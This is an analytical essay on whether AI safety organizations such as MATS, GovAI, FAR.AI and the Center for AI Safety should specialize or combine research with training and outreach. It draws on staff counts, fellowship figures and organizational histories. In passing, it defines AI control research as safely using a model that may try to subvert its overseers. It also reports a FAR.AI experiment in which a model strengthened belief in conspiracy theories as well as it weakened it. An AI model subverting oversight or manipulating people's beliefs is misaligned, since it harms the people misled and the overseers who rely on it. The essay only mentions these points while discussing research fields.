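# Should AI safety organizations specialize, or combine research with training and outreach?

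## Training organizations, research groups and groups that do both

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as people losing control of powerful systems or using them to cause mass casualties. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, only a few dozen people worked on these risks full time in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. They work in nonprofits, universities, government institutes and the AI companies themselves, often in groups of ten people or fewer.

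Some AI safety organizations only do research. Others, such as the fellowship program MATS and the course provider BlueDot Impact, exist to recruit and train new people. This is part of field-building, which means efforts to increase the number, skill or coordination of people working on AI safety. A few groups do research and also run courses, fellowships, events or public campaigns. People disagree about whether they should. A group that is good at research might also be the best place to learn it, or it might do better to leave training and public communication to organizations that specialize in them.

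### What the organizations produce

A research group produces findings in the form of papers, software, tests and policy reports. Much of the technical work falls under interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do) and AI control (finding ways to get useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers). Governance researchers study laws, standards and institutions. Findings also have to reach people who can use them. In *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, FAR.AI describes a route that starts with ideas from its own researchers, goes on to prototypes at close to the scale of the leading models, and ends with testing for AI developers before they release a model and technical help for governments.

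A training organization produces people who can do such work. One example is ARENA, a five-week course in London. In the impact report on its eighth course, ARENA (2026) explains that it advertises in narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board and its own mailing list, because it wants applicants who already know something about AI safety. The skills it teaches are just as useful for building more powerful AI, so whom it recruits matters as much as what it teaches. It received 571 applications for the course held in May and June 2026. Applicants took a coding test, some were then interviewed, and 27 people started the course. The process took four months, from when applications opened to the last day of teaching.

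The course began with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by reward) and evaluations, programming in pairs and attending talks by working researchers. They spent the last week building their own projects. On average, the 26 who finished rated their skill in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.3 afterwards, and guessed that learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks. These self-ratings are a better measure of confidence than of research ability. One participant valued the course for providing the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, rather than for saving time.

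After courses like this, which teach what is already known, trainees can move on to mentoring, in which a working researcher supervises their project on an unsolved problem. At MATS, which runs fellowships of ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley and London, mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. A research manager supports the trainee's progress without setting the direction of the research. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week to help with strategy, coordination and anything blocking progress.

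Placement, the last step, means helping trainees into jobs. ARENA gives part of its final week to careers talks and conversations with former participants. When the 2026 course ended, six participants had full-time safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes, and ARENA credits two of those to the participants' time there. BlueDot's effect on placement is also hard to measure. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had reached by the spring of 2026 now hold full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of them about 10 percent more likely to enter the field, which 80,000 Hours assumes rather than measures, the training would account for nearly 100 of those careers.

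Outreach is a different activity from training, although the same department often handles both. It is communication with people outside the field, such as the public, policymakers, journalists or possible recruits. *From Discovery to Deployment*, a FAR.AI newsletter, describes an event at which journalists questioned researchers and policymakers about when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do to the economy. The journalists left with sources and background for their reporting, and nobody expected them to become researchers. Training teaches a small number of people in much more depth. The two overlap in recruitment, and 80,000 Hours counts podcasts and videos as field-building because they are often a person's first contact with the subject. But outreach and training need different staff and different measures of success, and a group can close one program and keep the other.

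### One organization or two

A dedicated training organization is one that mainly trains or recruits people, while a research group is one that mainly produces research findings. A combined organization is one that does research and also runs training or outreach for outsiders, under one leadership and one budget.

A group's main product and whether it trains outsiders determine how to classify most borderline cases. MATS (2026) calls itself an educational research nonprofit, and its fellows do produce research, but it is a training organization because they work under mentors who are mostly employed elsewhere. A research group does not become a combined organization by training its own new hires, since every employer does that. University groups are harder to classify because, as 80,000 Hours points out, an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students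 over a career.

Arguments about combining or separating research and training are about how the same work is managed and funded. Suppose a group of thirty people, twenty of them researchers and ten running a fellowship, has one director and one budget. If it split into a research group and a training organization, each with its own director and budget, and everyone kept doing the same work, the total effort would stay the same. The split would change who sets priorities when the fellowship and a research deadline need the same person in the same week, whether spare research money can cover a shortfall in training, and how many finance managers the thirty people have to pay for.

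Whether the field needs both research and training is a separate question from whether one organization should do both. Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants at the large funder Coefficient Giving, argues that many people now joining research and policy organizations, including Redwood and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), would do more good by founding or helping to lead field-building projects. She may be right, but a researcher she persuades could either leave Redwood for MATS or start a fellowship inside Redwood, and her argument is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

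A second confusion is between separate jobs, separate teams and separate organizations.

Any of these organizations can divide its work among separate jobs or combine several tasks in one. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact sought a course specialist who would spend 20 percent of their time finding candidates, 30 percent designing and running courses, and 30 percent placing graduates. MATS is much larger and divides the work into narrower roles. About 28 of its roughly 71 staff in November 2026 were research managers, and others handled admissions, computing, housing and fellows' well-being.

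FAR.AI is a combined organization with a clear internal division of labor. Its *Team* page of late November 2026 lists 25 technical staff, eight people in events and programs and four in communications. The researchers do not have to handle event logistics, but all staff ultimately report to the same chief executive.

Separate organizations keep their own leaders and budgets even when they work closely together. Redwood's researchers mentor MATS fellows, and Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, sits on the MATS board, but neither organization can spend the other's money. Organizations can also share a building without merging. ARENA, for example, teaches at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a workspace that houses many safety groups. Constellation, a field-building nonprofit with a research center in Berkeley, helps run fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI but remains separate from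 both.

These distinctions matter because many complaints about combined organizations are really about jobs or teams. If good researchers make poor event organizers, the organization can hire event organizers, as FAR.AI has done without splitting in two. If the noise of a fellowship disturbs the researchers, a separate team on another floor may be enough. The case for a separate organization has to rest on something that cannot be divided within one organization, such as the director's attention, the freedom to move money between activities, or a shared reputation.

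### The organizations in late 2026

The staff sizes below are not equally reliable. Those for MATS, FAR.AI and Constellation come from counting the names on their staff pages. BlueDot Impact is changing too quickly for one figure. Its *Work with us* page gave a staff of seven in June 2026, and by November its *About us* page reported $71 million raised to date and a plan to reach 50 people within a year. The figures for Redwood, GovAI and the Center for AI Safety are one person's estimates, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The same post put MATS at 20 people, less than a third of the number on its staff page a year later, so the other three may also be larger now than the post estimated.

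| Organization | Kind | What it does | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Dedicated training | Research fellowships with outside mentors | About 71 staff |
| BlueDot Impact | Dedicated training | Free online courses, in-person programs, grants to people changing career | 7 staff in June 2026, with plans for 50; over 10,000 people trained |
| ARENA | Dedicated training | Five-week technical course | Two leads and four teaching assistants; 27 participants at the start of the 2026 course |
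| Constellation | Dedicated training, with other field-building | Fellowships, events, support for new organizations, a shared research center | About 34 staff |
| Redwood Research | Research | Technical research, chiefly on AI control | About 10 (2025 estimate) |
| Center for AI Safety | Combined | Research, advocacy and an introductory course | About 10, half in research and half in advocacy (2025 estimate) |
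| GovAI | Combined | Governance research and a fellowship | About 40 (2025 estimate) |
| FAR.AI | Combined | Technical research, workshops, grants, public communication | About 51 staff |

The combined organizations differ in which activities they combine. GovAI's fellowship trains people over several months. FAR.AI's field-building consists mainly of grants and of workshops where researchers meet, so lessons from a training program may not apply to it. Size also matters, because an organization of fifty people can have a separate events team, while in one of ten the same people may have to do everything.

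### How many people work in the field

The latest count of the whole field also comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025 (two people working half-time make one). Of these, 600 did technical work and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. For the new count, the author searched for organizations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. The list included 70 technical organizations and 45 others. For the non-technical ones, the author also guessed what share of the staff worked on AI safety.

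Some entries are too high. The list counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The omissions probably affect the total more. Another reader, who works on technical safety at a university, objected that many academics do safety research without belonging to anything called an AI safety organization, and that Chinese institutes were largely missing. The author accepted that the figure actually measures employment at AI safety organizations.

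The largest gap in the 2025 count may be at the AI companies. A Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), put the safety staff of four leading companies at roughly 373, out of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat, a site that summarized the column, gives about 200 for OpenAI alone, compared with 25 in the 2025 count. Part of the difference is probably because the definitions differ, since a company's safety staff can include people who police misuse of its products and do no research.

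For the question of specialization, a more serious flaw is that the count does not separate trainers from researchers. MATS and Constellation appear under technical research, while BlueDot and ARENA do not appear at all, so the count does not show how many people do field-building for a living. The number of trainees is easier to find. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Constellation and Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university groups, that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and only about 300 through fellowships for other kinds of work. Some people complete more than one fellowship, and most fellowships last only a few months. Even so, the programs would take in nearly twice as many people in a year as were working in the entire field according to the 2025 count, and each research fellow needs a mentor.

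## The case for separate organizations

In late 2012, the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI, moved its training in clear thinking into a new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Around the start of 2013, it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, which teaches and promotes new technology, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Summit had been the institute's main form of publicity since 2006. But its speakers talked about whatever technology interested them, as JoshuaFox noted in *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

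A past donor who writes as Larks welcomed MIRI's sale of the Summit in a comment under JoshuaFox's post. Larks had found it bizarre that MIRI gave stage time to people who didn't really agree with it, and thought "in general non-core activities should be spun off." Larks also expected to give MIRI more money because of the sale.

To apply this principle, an organization has to know which of its activities are core. The Summit was an easy case, since most of its talks had little to do with the institute's research. CFAR was harder because JoshuaFox called the rationality work a distraction but granted that it had brought in committed researchers.

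The broader argument for separation is that the field will get more good research and more capable newcomers if different organizations produce them. It rests partly on four practical premises. A director has limited attention, so a fellowship and a research program under the same director will compete for it. Staff tend to favor work with visible results, and papers are easier to count than well-trained people. Researchers who teach or organize events have less time for research, and other people could do much of the teaching and organizing while giving up less valuable work. Finally, funders may find it easier to judge and support an organization that does one thing.

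Two other arguments would apply even if a combined organization had plenty of money and a director able to manage all its work. One is that a research group can't be a neutral guide to the field for the people it trains. The other is that research, training and advocacy put each other's reputations at risk when they share a name.

### Neutrality between research agendas

Suppose a group that studies AI control starts a fellowship. Its researchers are the most convenient mentors, so most of the projects will be about control. The fellows are new to the field and can't easily compare control with interpretability or more theoretical work, so many of them will adopt their mentors' opinions. After three months the group knows better than any other employer which fellows are good, and it can make them offers first. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the group can end up with the strongest fellows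 while the others leave with skills that suit one research agenda. If that agenda fails, all the fellows will have to learn something else.

An independent training program can recruit mentors from groups that disagree with each other, as MATS does. It also has no research jobs to fill, so it loses nothing whichever group its best graduates join.

Some evidence on this comes from complaints that anonymous critics of Redwood Research published in 2023. At the time, Redwood did research and also ran a shared office, Constellation, and a bootcamp, MLAB. The critics thought the office and bootcamp made Redwood a gatekeeper, with effects on the field well beyond its own staff. They also described MLAB as one of Redwood's successful recruiting efforts. But MLAB taught basic machine learning engineering, which is useful under almost any research agenda, so the complaint fits a later program, REMIX,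 better. REMIX put junior people to work on interpretability methods that Redwood itself expected to stop pursuing within six months.

In a footnote, the critics described a talk at a machine learning camp in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23. The speaker told participants that only Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and sat on Redwood's board, had a good research agenda. The speaker said that Christiano sent all his research ideas to Redwood, so the best they could aim for was a job there, since they weren't smart enough for ARC.

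The critics compared this with how people talked about MIRI between 2015 and 2017, including at CFAR workshops. MIRI had published little that outsiders could evaluate, so people who recommended working there were mostly trusting its staff. MIRI later said that the research directions it pursued in those years had failed.

The story of the camp is secondhand and concerns one speaker. The critics did not say that Redwood organized the camp or employed the speaker. They told the story to show how highly people who recruit for the field regard Redwood. It is therefore better evidence that newcomers get one-sided advice than that combined organizations cause it. If the camp was independent of Redwood, the story counts against the neutrality argument, because an independent program would have been sending people to one employer.

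Dedicated programs do have preferences, which matter most when they choose mentors. A MATS fellow can choose only among mentors whom MATS has accepted, so MATS influences what its fellows work on. MATS has ties to Redwood through mentors and a board seat, though these don't show that it favors Redwood. A large funder that pays for both research groups and training programs can have a similar influence, because its opinion of an agenda affects how many people learn it and how many jobs there are in it.

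The length of a program also matters. AFFINE, a month-long seminar on the theory of aligning superintelligent AI, took thirty participants in 2026. Its organizers argue that the people running most training programs want results within months, which pushes newcomers toward problems that are easy to make progress on, even when harder ones matter more. If they are right, a program can be neutral between employers and still favor work that fits into ten or twelve weeks. AFFINE's organizers openly favored one kind of work, telling participants that they were there for ambitious theoretical work and should not do anything empirical.

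There is nothing wrong with a research group teaching newcomers its own agenda if applicants know about it in advance. Doctoral students usually join a laboratory to work on the supervisor's research problems, and few people think the supervisor should be neutral. A group that believes its agenda is the best one has good reason to teach it, and probably teaches it better than anyone else could. It becomes a problem when the group advertises a general introduction to the field but teaches its own part of it, or when newcomers have nowhere else to go.

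In 2022, when the field was much smaller, a single respected group with a bootcamp and a popular office could influence a large share of newcomers. Many more fellowships are running in 2026, so any one group's fellowship matters much less. The preferences of the largest independent programs now matter more, because those programs choose mentors for so many people.

### Advocacy and the reputation of research

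Few readers of a safety study can check it themselves. Politicians and journalists in particular have to judge whether the researchers would have reported the opposite result if they had found it. This is harder to believe of a group that also campaigns for a ban on advanced AI, since a finding that AI is dangerous helps its campaign. Even if the finding is sound, opponents have an easy reason to dismiss it.

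Campaigns also need a different style from research. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how ControlAI, a British campaign group, worked with online creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You." Such a title may be a good way to reach people who would never read a policy report, but a laboratory that wanted a government to rely on its test results would probably not want its name on the video.

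ControlAI has close ties to Conjecture, a research company, and their history shows how one organization's reputation can affect another's. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in March 2022. It raised about $10 million, mostly from investors, and did technical research in London. It also ran Refine, an incubator for new researchers. Leahy, the chief executive, spent much of his time talking to policymakers and the press.

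In 2023 the critics who had written about Redwood published a critique of Conjecture. They judged most of its published research poor. They also reported that Conjecture had overstated its standing in the field to government officials, and that its outreach was damaging goodwill among policymakers. Readers could not check the claims about government because the sources had asked for confidentiality. The critics then judged the company as a whole, advising researchers to work elsewhere and funders to hold back until it changed. That advice would have hurt a Conjecture researcher who had never met a policymaker as much as anyone else there. It could also have harmed MATS's and ARENA's programs in London, because Conjecture was their legal and financial host at the time.

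In October 2023, shortly before an international AI summit in Britain, Leahy launched Control AI, a campaign for a pause in developing the most advanced systems, according to Best of AI's *Sunak’s global AI safety summit risks achieving very little, warns tech boss* (2023), a summary of a Guardian report. ControlAI's *About Us* page lists Andrea Miotti as founder and chief executive, and describes a nonprofit with its own legal form in Britain and the United States. Miotti had joined Conjecture in June 2022 as head of strategy and governance, according to The Org's career profile, *Andrea Miotti*. Alfour designed ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers, and Adam Shimi, who had run Refine, became one of its policy researchers. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he would become ControlAI's US director.

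Conjecture and ControlAI were separate organizations but had many of the same people, which may have mattered more for their reputations than the formal separation. ControlAI ran a campaign to ban deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) from December 2023 to June 2024, and its *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists 64 British legislators who endorsed it. In January 2024, Leahy argued for action on deepfakes and an international limit on the computing power used to train AI in a TIME interview, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. TIME introduced him as the chief executive of Conjecture, so a reader would have had no reason to think that the research company and the campaign were separate. Still, the history doesn't show that campaigning harmed Conjecture's standing as a research group, because critics had called its research weak months before ControlAI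 began.

The deepfake campaign shows what a research group would risk by campaigning. Leahy told TIME that deepfakes were a good first step because nearly everyone could agree that they were bad. That is a sensible way to choose a campaign, but people would stop trusting a research group that chose its conclusions that way. People were still arguing about the campaign two years later. In a comment on Alfour's *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), a reader called it misleading, said its statistics had been picked for being extreme, and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour replied that the campaign had made specific claims about fraud and sexual abuse, and had set out its full arguments in a policy report. Miotti has answered a similar accusation, that ControlAI's leaders were deceptive about existential risk, by pointing out that they had discussed the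 subject in public for years. Whoever is right, these arguments are about honesty, and a research group that faced many of them would lose people's trust.

Alfour thinks the concern with reputation has done harm. Before ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers about human extinction, he writes, policy experts warned that the subject was too far outside what politicians would accept. In a little over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign for binding regulation. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on the subject, which Alfour credits to the campaign. He thinks most lawmakers had never heard of the risk, and that organizations worried about seeming respectable had wasted years in which they could have told them.

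A commenter on the post was less impressed by the 112 signatures, counting only 35 from the 650 members of the House of Commons. A motion about AI chatbots, unconnected to extinction, had recently attracted 33. The commenter also looked up five of the signatories and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Another commenter argued that signing a vague statement is much easier for a politician than passing a law that stops companies from making money. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI, which is a stronger commitment than a signature, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to ControlAI.

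Even if Alfour is right about lawmakers, his evidence comes from a dedicated campaign group. It shows that such a group can talk bluntly about extinction and still get meetings, but not that a research group could do the same and keep its reputation for impartiality. As the commenter noticed, Ben Lake's speech drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Supporters of separation want roughly this arrangement, with one organization producing the evidence and another presenting it to politicians.

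Alfour also argues that honesty requires people who believe in extinction risk to make that belief clear if they work at a policy organization, even if silence would get them more access. Separation could make such silence easier, since a research group can say that public warnings are someone else's job. But researchers can state what they believe, in a paper or when a journalist asks, without running a campaign.

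Some combined organizations have gone further without obvious damage. The Center for AI Safety, for example, published a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading academics and the heads of AI companies. Alfour says this is the evidence he shares most often with lawmakers. Much of the statement's authority comes from its signatories, and a body known only for campaigning might have found it harder to get their signatures.

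## The case for combining research and training

Many AI safety organizations grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. By 2015 many of its members were enthusiastic about "meta" work, or recruiting people and raising money for good causes instead of working on the causes directly. In *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it* (2015), Peter Wildeford (writing as Peter Hurford) worried that they would take this too far. He recalled a college joke about a "Club Club" whose members would meet only to discuss how to advertise the club and find more members. A movement could end up like this if it taught its recruits that recruiting was the best thing they could do.

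Wildeford also thought that long chains of indirect work were fragile. He had helped pay for a plan in which an employee would find volunteer mentors, the mentors would advise new student groups, the groups would recruit students, and the students would later give money to charity. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole chain succeeds only about a third of the time. AI safety has chains of similar length. A student might take a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then a MATS fellowship, and then get a research job, and the research might not turn out to be useful.

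In a follow-up, Rohin Shah, who coordinated local effective altruism groups, doubted that a real Club Club would arise, because even the most indirect organizations ultimately helped somebody who did direct work. He worried more about double counting. Suppose five organizations each spend $1,000 on the same person, who then does an extra $2,000 worth of good. Each can honestly say that the good would not have happened without its help and that it doubled its money, but together they have spent $5,000. In the same way, BlueDot, ARENA and MATS could all count one researcher as a success.

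Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, objected that Wildeford had not shown that there was too much meta work. Since nobody wanted a movement that did only meta work, Todd argued, the question was how much was already being done. He estimated that it took up less than 5 percent of the movement's resources and thought 10 to 20 percent would be about right. Wildeford was splitting his own donations equally between meta and direct work and hoped to set an example. By Todd's estimate, the movement would do ten times as much meta work if it followed that example.

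These arguments concern how much a movement should spend on recruiting. The case for combining research and training also requires that a group trains people better, or gains more from training them, because it does research. Two remarks from the debate offer some support for this. Wildeford suggested that good direct work may be the best way to attract people. A reader called Howie, commenting on Shah's post, suggested that a community might learn more from direct work because the feedback is better and people become experts in something. Another reader compared the alternative to a company that hires lots of people before it has worked out its business model.

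### Feedback from research and from training

Researchers regularly find out that they were wrong, as when an experiment fails or a method that worked on a small model stops working on a larger one. People who have been through this recently are less likely to teach a technique nobody uses any more, or to tell trainees that a hard problem is nearly solved. This matters more in AI than in most subjects because a curriculum can go out of date within a year.

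But research results don't show how well an organization trains people. A failed experiment can disprove a hypothesis without showing whether last summer's fellows learned to design experiments, and a group could publish excellent papers for years while running a poor course. The organization also has to apply what it knows from research to its training. Redwood's REMIX program taught methods that Redwood expected to drop soon.

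To learn whether training works, an organization has to follow the people it trained, which it can do without employing researchers. Pivotal, a dedicated fellowship program with 129 alumni from seven cohorts, reports where its alumni have gone, including the UK's AI Security Institute and GovAI. GovAI has done research throughout its ten years, but according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it has only now built its first comprehensive database of what its alumni did next. It had some figures before that, but doing research had not led it to keep better records than a program that only trains.

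A group that combines research and training sees some things that a training-only program usually misses. When a combined group hires a former trainee, it can watch that person work for years and compare the result with what it predicted at the end of the program. In 2025, GovAI offered longer-term jobs to three of its former research scholars, who had come for one-year visiting positions. One of them, John Halstead, now leads its team on threat modeling, which studies how people might use AI to cause harm. His colleagues are well placed to say what the year as a scholar prepared him for and what he had to learn afterwards, while a training-only program might know only his job title.

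However, a group sees this only for the people it hires, whom it already rated highly. If it hires four of eighty fellows, it never finds out whether it misjudged some of the other seventy-six unless it tracks them, as a dedicated program would. A program with alumni at twenty employers knows less about each person but can discover that someone whom one mentor rated poorly has done well elsewhere. It can also ask the employers what its graduates lack, which should be easy at MATS because many of the mentors work for those employers. The main advantage of combining research and training is therefore faster and more detailed feedback. Researchers who share an office with the training staff can tell them that a skill has become useless without anyone having to organize a survey.

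### Training as a job interview

In a fellowship, an employer can spend months watching someone choose a problem, get stuck and ask for help, whereas a normal hiring process allows a few hours of tests and conversation. The fellow also learns about the employer and can leave at the end without having quit a job.

Anthropic runs the largest program of this kind for which hiring figures are available. More than 200 people have taken part in its four-month fellowship since early 2025, and over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time. Few nonprofits have enough vacancies to match that, but several also recruit through training. MIRI's technical governance team said that finding full-time hires was one of the main goals of its eight-week fellowship for 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group, hired a researcher from its 2025 summer fellowship. In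 *From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI announced a paid fellowship of three to six months that could lead to a permanent job. Redwood hired people through its bootcamps.

It is hard to know how many of these people the same employers would have hired anyway, because most of the selection happens before the fellowship begins. In 2025, GovAI received 18,000 applications for about 80 places on its three-month fellowships, or more than 200 for each place. Anyone selected from that pool is likely to be a good candidate for a research job, and three months of supervision mainly help GovAI choose among strong candidates.

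Using a training program to hire can also make the training worse. The quickest way to find a good employee is to admit people who are nearly ready, but those people have the least to learn. MIRI looked for applicants with research or policy experience who could work alone for long stretches. Anthropic is more open and does not require a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. Still, someone who needs to learn the basics would be better off at ARENA than in either program.

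A group can get most of this benefit without running a program. A Redwood researcher who mentors a MATS fellow for ten weeks learns nearly as much about the fellow as they would in a Redwood fellowship, while MATS handles admissions, housing and visas. Redwood gives up control over who gets in and the first chance to make an offer. That is a loss to Redwood, but the field loses little if the fellow takes an equally useful job elsewhere. For the field, the job interview argument is strongest when the research is so unusual that only the group doing it can tell who would be good at it.

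### The credibility of working researchers

Wildeford's example of direct work attracting people was GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best ones to donors. GiveWell had spent little on marketing and concentrated on the quality of its research, and that quality attracted many donors, including a large foundation. A newcomer to AI safety might likewise trust a course more if its teachers wrote the papers on the reading list, whether or not active researchers teach better.

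GiveWell is an awkward example for supporters of combined organizations, though, because it attracted people by doing research well and left most of the promotion to others, which is closer to how a pure research group works. In a comment on Wildeford's post, Stefan Schubert agreed that direct work helps with recruiting, since it is easier to explain than a long chain of indirect effects. But he thought the benefit would shrink quickly, because a movement needs only a few good examples to point to. AI safety has many more such examples now than it did in 2015, and any training program can use them. MATS, for example, advertises "field-leading research mentorship" from people it mostly does not employ.

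Combined organizations can attract many applicants, but the number of applications is a poor measure of credibility. According to LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Institute for Law & AI, which publishes legal research and runs fellowships, received 6,089 applications for its main fellowship in 2025, up from 638 the year before. Its researchers can't have become nearly ten times as credible in a year. Wider advertising and growing interest in AI are more likely explanations, and they would increase applications to a dedicated training program just as much.

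### Three organizations that do both

GovAI is the best test of whether research and training can work in one organization, because both are large parts of its work. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, and spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people, and its annual report lists 28 papers and reports, many with outside co-authors. In one paper, researchers ran a randomized trial of AI tools for legal work and found productivity gains of 34 to 140 percent on most of the tasks tested. GovAI also advises governments and AI companies, and one of its directors served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models.

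A separate team of four, with its own director, runs GovAI's training. In 2025 it held two three-month fellowships in London and one in Washington, with 81 fellows by the team's count, or 74 by the executive director's. It also ran a part-time policy course, which 16 people completed, and supported 15 research scholars. About 60 percent of alumni are in longer-term AI governance jobs a year after their fellowship. With so many applicants for each place, some alumni would surely have found such jobs without GovAI, and comparing alumni with people who narrowly missed a place would show how many.

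GovAI gains most from combining research and training with its scholars. They spend their year researching GovAI's own topics, so the same salary pays for a paper and for someone's training. The fellowships are less closely tied to its research. On the newer "applied track," for people who want to work in areas such as communications or operations, fellows take on projects from GovAI or other organizations. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* advertisement lists FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute among these organizations. A dedicated program could run that track equally well. The track also accepts people who want to manage research or training programs, which is a small step toward Wildeford's Club Club, though the field may well need such managers.

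GovAI kept all these functions in 2025, which was also its first full year as an independent organization.

FAR.AI started with less specialization. According to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it had about 12 staff at the end of 2023. Five did technical work, and a team of three supported them, ran a shared office for 40 people, and organized workshops. It has since set up a separate team for events and programs. In one of its experiments, with nearly 3,000 people, an AI model was as good at strengthening belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it. More than 300 researchers attended its workshop in San Diego in December 2025. FAR.AI's staff know the machine learning community from their own research, which helps them decide whom to invite and what to discuss.

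FAR.AI has much less experience with training. Its fellowship was still a plan in January 2026, when *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) set a target of at least 20 fellows a year. The money was for both research and field-building, including doubling the 15-person research team and adding a third large workshop each year. FAR.AI's record up to then shows that a research group can organize events for other researchers, which is easier than supervising beginners for months.

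FAR.AI has also spun off one of its functions. In 2023 it helped organize the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of leading scientists from China and the West. It also took on the Safe AI Forum, which runs these meetings, as a sponsored project that could use FAR.AI's legal status and administration until it had its own. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that the project had become an independent nonprofit, and that both sides had always intended the arrangement to be temporary. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined the new nonprofit's board. The separation does not suggest that the combination had failed.

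The Center for AI Safety offers the widest mix of activities. Besides its own research, it has run an introductory course on machine learning safety and a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety tests, both described on its *CAIS Field Building* page. In 2026 it advertised a three-month fellowship for scholars in economics, law and international relations. It has also given outside researchers free use of a cluster of 256 high-end AI chips, and its own research interns run experiments on its internal cluster. If these are the same cluster, one purchase serves both research and field-building.

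A separate body, the CAIS Action Fund, does the lobbying, probably because of US tax law. The Center is a 501(c)(3) charity, so its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but lobbying can't be a substantial part of its work. It can choose a spending limit instead of that vague standard, but the limit starts at 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission and never rises above $1 million a year. Publishing a fair analysis of a policy generally doesn't count as lobbying, while asking a senator to vote for a bill does. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), which can lobby without these limits, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. It began in July 2023, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax filings, lists two employees and revenue of about $719,000 for that year. Since the law gave the Center a strong reason to create a second body, we can't infer from the split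 whether lobbying was distracting its researchers or harming their reputation.

The Center's expansion in June 2026 is more informative, because its leaders had more choice about how to structure it. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced a new president who would lead the Center's research and strategy and also strengthen its field-building. It also introduced the Frontier Security Institute in Washington, which advises the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and Congress on advanced AI. The institute has its own executive director, chief operating officer, research director and head of communications. The Center calls it a new organization but also "Frontier Security Institute at CAIS," and does not mention a separate budget, so it may not be a full spin-out. Even so, the Center kept research and training under one leader, with a separate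 leader for its national security work.

These organizations have grown while doing both kinds of work, so combining them does not inevitably make an organization fail early. Their growth is much weaker evidence that combining works better, because MATS and BlueDot have also grown quickly, and a nonprofit can keep an inefficient mix of programs for as long as funders will pay for it. GovAI's published accounts give a single figure for staff costs that covers researchers, fellows and operations staff, so an outsider can't work out what it spends to train one fellow or compare that with the cost at MATS. Choosing organizations that kept both functions also leaves out any that tried and gave up. Wildeford now works at a combined organization, as chief strategy officer of IAPS, an AI policy institute that does research and selected 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants in 2025.

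## Spin-outs and shared programs

FAR.AI was the legal host of the Safe AI Forum until the project could operate on its own. Other new programs can get similar help from a research group, a university or a nonprofit that specializes in hosting. The host lends its staff, bank account and reputation while the program is too small to have its own, and the two separate once the program has a leader and donors. CFAR began inside the institute that became MIRI, and Constellation began inside Redwood. On this view, a program may do better as part of a larger organization in its first year but be better off independent by its fourth.

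Organizations can also divide the work by agreement. Research groups supply mentors, while a dedicated organization finds and houses the trainees and keeps their projects moving. MATS is both a spin-out and a shared program. It developed inside other institutions, and it still relies on mentors it doesn't employ.

### How MATS became independent

MATS started as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a collaboration between Stanford faculty and students. According to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, SERI had existed since May 2020 and ran a summer research program for undergraduates. The MATS pilot had five participants, all from an online course that later became BlueDot Impact. They spent six weeks in a part-time reading group before starting two-month research projects.

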